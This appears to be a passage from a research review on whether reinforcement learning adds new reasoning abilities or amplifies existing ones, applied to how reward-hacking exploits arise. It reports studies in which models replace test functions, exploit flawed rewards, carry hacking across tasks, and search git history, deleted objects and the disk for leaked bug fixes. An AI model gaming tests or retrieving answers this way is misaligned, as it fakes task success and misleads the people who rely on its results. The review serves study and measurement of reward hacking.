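Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For one problem with a success rate of p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that gives the chance of sampling a rare exploit. Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all failures. If one attempt out of ten passes, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

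Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, has risen from 2% to 54%, but pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 60%. The model has become much more reliable on fewer problems. If training had added abilities instead, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get very many attempts.

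### The case for amplification

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that starting models caught up with their trained versions and usually overtook them as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition maths and tested it on held-out problems from the same collection.

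| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The paper reports the same pattern in code. In one range of problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. Only one of those 20 was new, and the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

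A wrong argument in maths can end in the right number, so lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school-maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Lower entropy after training did not fully explain the result either, because the trained model still fell behind when they raised its temperature to match the starting model's entropy. Distillation, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

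*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. It focused on models from ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues for keeping a policy exploring through a very long training run. ProRL was a leading example of training that seemed to add abilities, and the two papers share four authors. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts at each.

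The developers of most of these models have not published their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models themselves on known mixtures of maths datasets, each with its own recognisable solution format. During reinforcement learning on school maths, the models quickly converged on a single format.

The winning format was not always the most common or the most accurate. One model started with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and the second format won. When the researchers doubled the data in the first format, the starting shares were similar, but the first format won. It was the less accurate of the two at the start, and overall accuracy fell. The exploit that is most common at the start also does not always win.

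### Rewards unrelated to correctness

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) also supports amplification. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

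Researchers disagree about what the training brought out. One explanation is that clipping favours the model's existing habits, which here included reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. A third explanation is that stronger models improve under random rewards regardless of their family. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

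Random rewards do not help in every setting. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model trained on prompts of random tokens responded very differently depending on whether the prompts also included instructions for solving maths problems. An exploit can likewise spread without causing a higher reward, so an experiment needs a control run in which the exploit earns no extra reward, like the one Wong and colleagues used.

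### The case for new abilities

*The Invisible Leash* also contains some evidence for new abilities. On three puzzle tasks, including a harder graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a much wider gap. It trained a version of Qwen3-4B on a family of programming puzzles that the model had never fully solved in 128 attempts. After training in stages, the model solved the whole family.

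Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning creates abilities by combining simpler skills. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could learn through reinforcement learning to apply two known functions in sequence. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that a large pretrained model may already be able to combine functions, so training might only have made it do so more often. They therefore pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules.

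Each rule lets the model replace a short string with a single letter. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". In pretraining, the model saw only chains of single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long word to one letter within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward if the format and the final letter were right. The harder words needed too many single steps to fit, so the model had to take shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

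On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but the trained model solved some of them with only 16 attempts. Training did not include these levels, so the model must have learned the shortcuts on easier words and reused them. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. Learning them depended heavily on pretraining. Models that had seen single steps in long chains learned shortcuts sooner, while a model that had seen a similar number of steps in shorter chains did much worse.

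The researchers found a similar result with Qwen3-4B. They first fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO. The resulting model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, within 16 attempts per circuit. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. The GRPO-trained model also correctly used a simplification that neither stage of training had required.

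### Where the dispute stands

The dispute was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that conflicting findings often reflect how well the starting model already fits the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this explanation. Its trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the starting model on competition maths as k grew, but kept it on a logic puzzle that pretraining data probably covered less well. A trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead on both.

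The length of training matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-maths problems that a model got right after training. Before training, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but it solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, continuing training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper attributes partly to modest improvements in reasoning.

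Studies of models' internal activations have not settled this question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning that had no measurable effect early in training but a clear effect by the end, and concluded that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right about different parts of a model. The 13 features may also have had early effects that were too small to measure.

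For tasks that resemble the pretraining data, the better default assumption is that training amplifies behavior the starting model could already produce. The evidence that training creates new abilities is strongest when the model already has the parts of a solution and earns rewards on easier problems that need only some of them.

### Small steps towards an exploit

Exploits that use ordinary Python, such as replacing `run_tests()`, mostly resemble the familiar tasks. A long exploit of an unusual testing tool is more like the puzzles, and training could teach the model to produce it by rewarding its parts first.

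Suppose an exploit combines three habits, each of which appears independently in 1% of the starting model's rollouts. The starting model produces the exploit once in a million rollouts, so a run of 51,200 rollouts has only about a 5% chance of sampling it. Suppose also that the first habit is harmless and often appears in correct solutions. If training on those solutions raises that habit's rate to 50%, the full exploit appears once in 20,000 rollouts, and a run of the same length at that rate would have a 92% chance of sampling it. If the second habit's rate also rises to 50%, the exploit appears once in 400 rollouts and should turn up within a few steps. The habit of writing a `run_tests()` function probably spread this way in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

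GRPO does not reinforce every shortcut that appears in a successful rollout. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that it favours a feature if it is more common among the successes for a prompt than among the failures. In simplified form, the push towards the feature is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

where n of the G rollouts succeed, k⁺ of the successes have the feature, and k⁻ of the failures do. Suppose that four of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. The result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less common. Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning would copy the step, because it appears in half of the solutions that pass.

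In the artificial language, the reward did not check whether each step followed the rules, so a model could earn it with invalid steps, much as an incorrect program can pass weak tests. Invalid steps stayed common with rejection sampling but were rare with GRPO, presumably because they usually led to the wrong letter. GRPO can therefore remove unreliable exploits, but it would strengthen a reliable one, such as a fake test function that nearly always works.

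Training can also make an exploit too rare to sample in practice. The falling pass@256 scores mean that some rare solutions became even rarer, and the same could happen to a rare exploit, which the starting model would then be more likely to produce than the trained one.

### What an experiment would have to measure

Researchers could start by comparing the rollouts from a training run with an equal number of samples from a frozen copy of the starting model, using the same prompts, temperature and probability cut-off (top-p) for both. Yue and colleagues, for example, trained some models at temperature 1 but tested them at 0.6 with a 95% cut-off, which can hide rare behaviour that would appear during training. They would then check every rollout against the true reward and group the exploits by method. If several training runs found a method that did not appear in several frozen samples of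 the same size, training probably made that method easier to reach.

Finding no exploits in the frozen sample of 51,200 rollouts would suggest only that the starting rate was below about one in 17,000, not that it was zero. To estimate rates too low for the sample to detect, the researchers could take the first exploit from the training run and calculate, token by token, how likely the starting model was to write it. Suppose the starting model gave the exploit's code a chance of one in 40 million, and the policy that wrote it gave it one in 500. Training would account for most of the difference, but some would arise because a policy usually assigns a higher probability to its own output than another model does. The researchers could measure this bias by making the same comparison on honest solutions from the same training step. The calculation would also miss other ways of writing the same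 exploit, so the starting model's rate for the method as a whole could be much higher.

To test whether small steps led to the exploit, the researchers would have to remove one. They could copy the policy before the first exploit and train the copies on the same problems, with and without a reward for the harmless habit they suspect came earlier. In the `run_tests()` environment, this would mean dropping correct solutions that define their own test function. If exploits then appeared much later or not at all over many runs, the habit had probably helped the model reach them.

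### Exploits learned on earlier tasks

Developers often train one model on many tasks in turn, so an exploit it finds by exploration in one run can be part of its prior in the next. This makes it harder to say what "the starting model" could produce, because the model may have been unable to produce an exploit after pretraining but produced it commonly by the start of a later run.

Researchers tested an early version of this idea in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sampled five answers to each question, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. After 15 rounds on four tasks that rewarded behaviour such as flattery, the model exploited flawed rewards 2.6 times as often as before on four other tasks. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, came when the model chose between a sound program and a list of special cases that passed an incorrect test. All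 the tasks were multiple choice, so the experiment measured how often the model picked an exploit, not whether it could find one.

In later experiments, such as Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, models had to write the exploits themselves, and carry-over still occurred. EleutherAI found much stronger carry-over in GPT-OSS than in Qwen3. A PRIME model returned to hacking soon after a period of honest training.

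### Searching for leaked answers

Many training environments for coding agents use a real bug from a public repository. The environment's developer copies the repository, resets it to a point before the fix, and rewards the agent if its version passes the tests. Git, which records the repository's history, does not immediately delete later versions after a reset, so the fix may still be on disk. An agent that finds and copies it earns the same reward as one that works out the fix itself.

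*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for such leaks when there are none. Gui chose 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, mostly ones models solved only some of the time. Gui removed all later versions from the repositories, blocked the network, and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a separate baseline.

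Nearly every model tried to recover the answer on some tasks. They typically tried to solve the task themselves first and searched for the answer when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions in the repository's history, then for deleted versions in Git's internal storage, and finally for another copy of the code elsewhere on the disk. On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository in a way that might leave the fix recoverable. It searched the repository, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to planning its own solution. No model searched on two of the easier tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

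These counts need some caution because Gui records whether a behaviour appeared in any of the three attempts, not how often, and because the most severe category includes listing system folders, which can be ordinary work. Gui treats searches of installed packages as legitimate on a task about a broken build system. Those were the only searches by Claude Opus 4.8 that matched any category, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem.

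By contrast, the coding-agent company Cursor audited SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, and found that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 in its "Max" setting retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the two results describe the same tasks, the model could have solved about three quarters of the problems for which it had retrieved a fix without retrieving it. It would then have been retrieving fixes even when it did not need them, whereas the attempts in Gui's experiment were concentrated on hard problems. The two tests differed in their tasks, tools and internet access, any of which could explain why the same model behaved differently.

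Gui argues that the models learned to search for fixes during earlier training, in environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible because such leaks are easy to create and copying a fix would have earned full reward. It would also explain why the models kept searching in an environment where searching could not succeed. But Gui did not test the models before and after reinforcement learning, and they could have learned the behavior elsewhere. They may have learned it from human developers, who often check whether a newer version already fixes a bug. They may also have read about leaks in coding benchmarks, which developers have discussed publicly since 2025, or learned the commands from another model's solutions.

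To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same repositories, leaving the later versions in place for one copy and removing them for the other. Both copies and the starting model would then attempt new tasks in a sealed environment like Gui's. If all three searched for fixes equally often, the habit would have come from earlier training. If only the copy trained with the later versions present searched more often than the starting model, access to those versions would be the likely cause.
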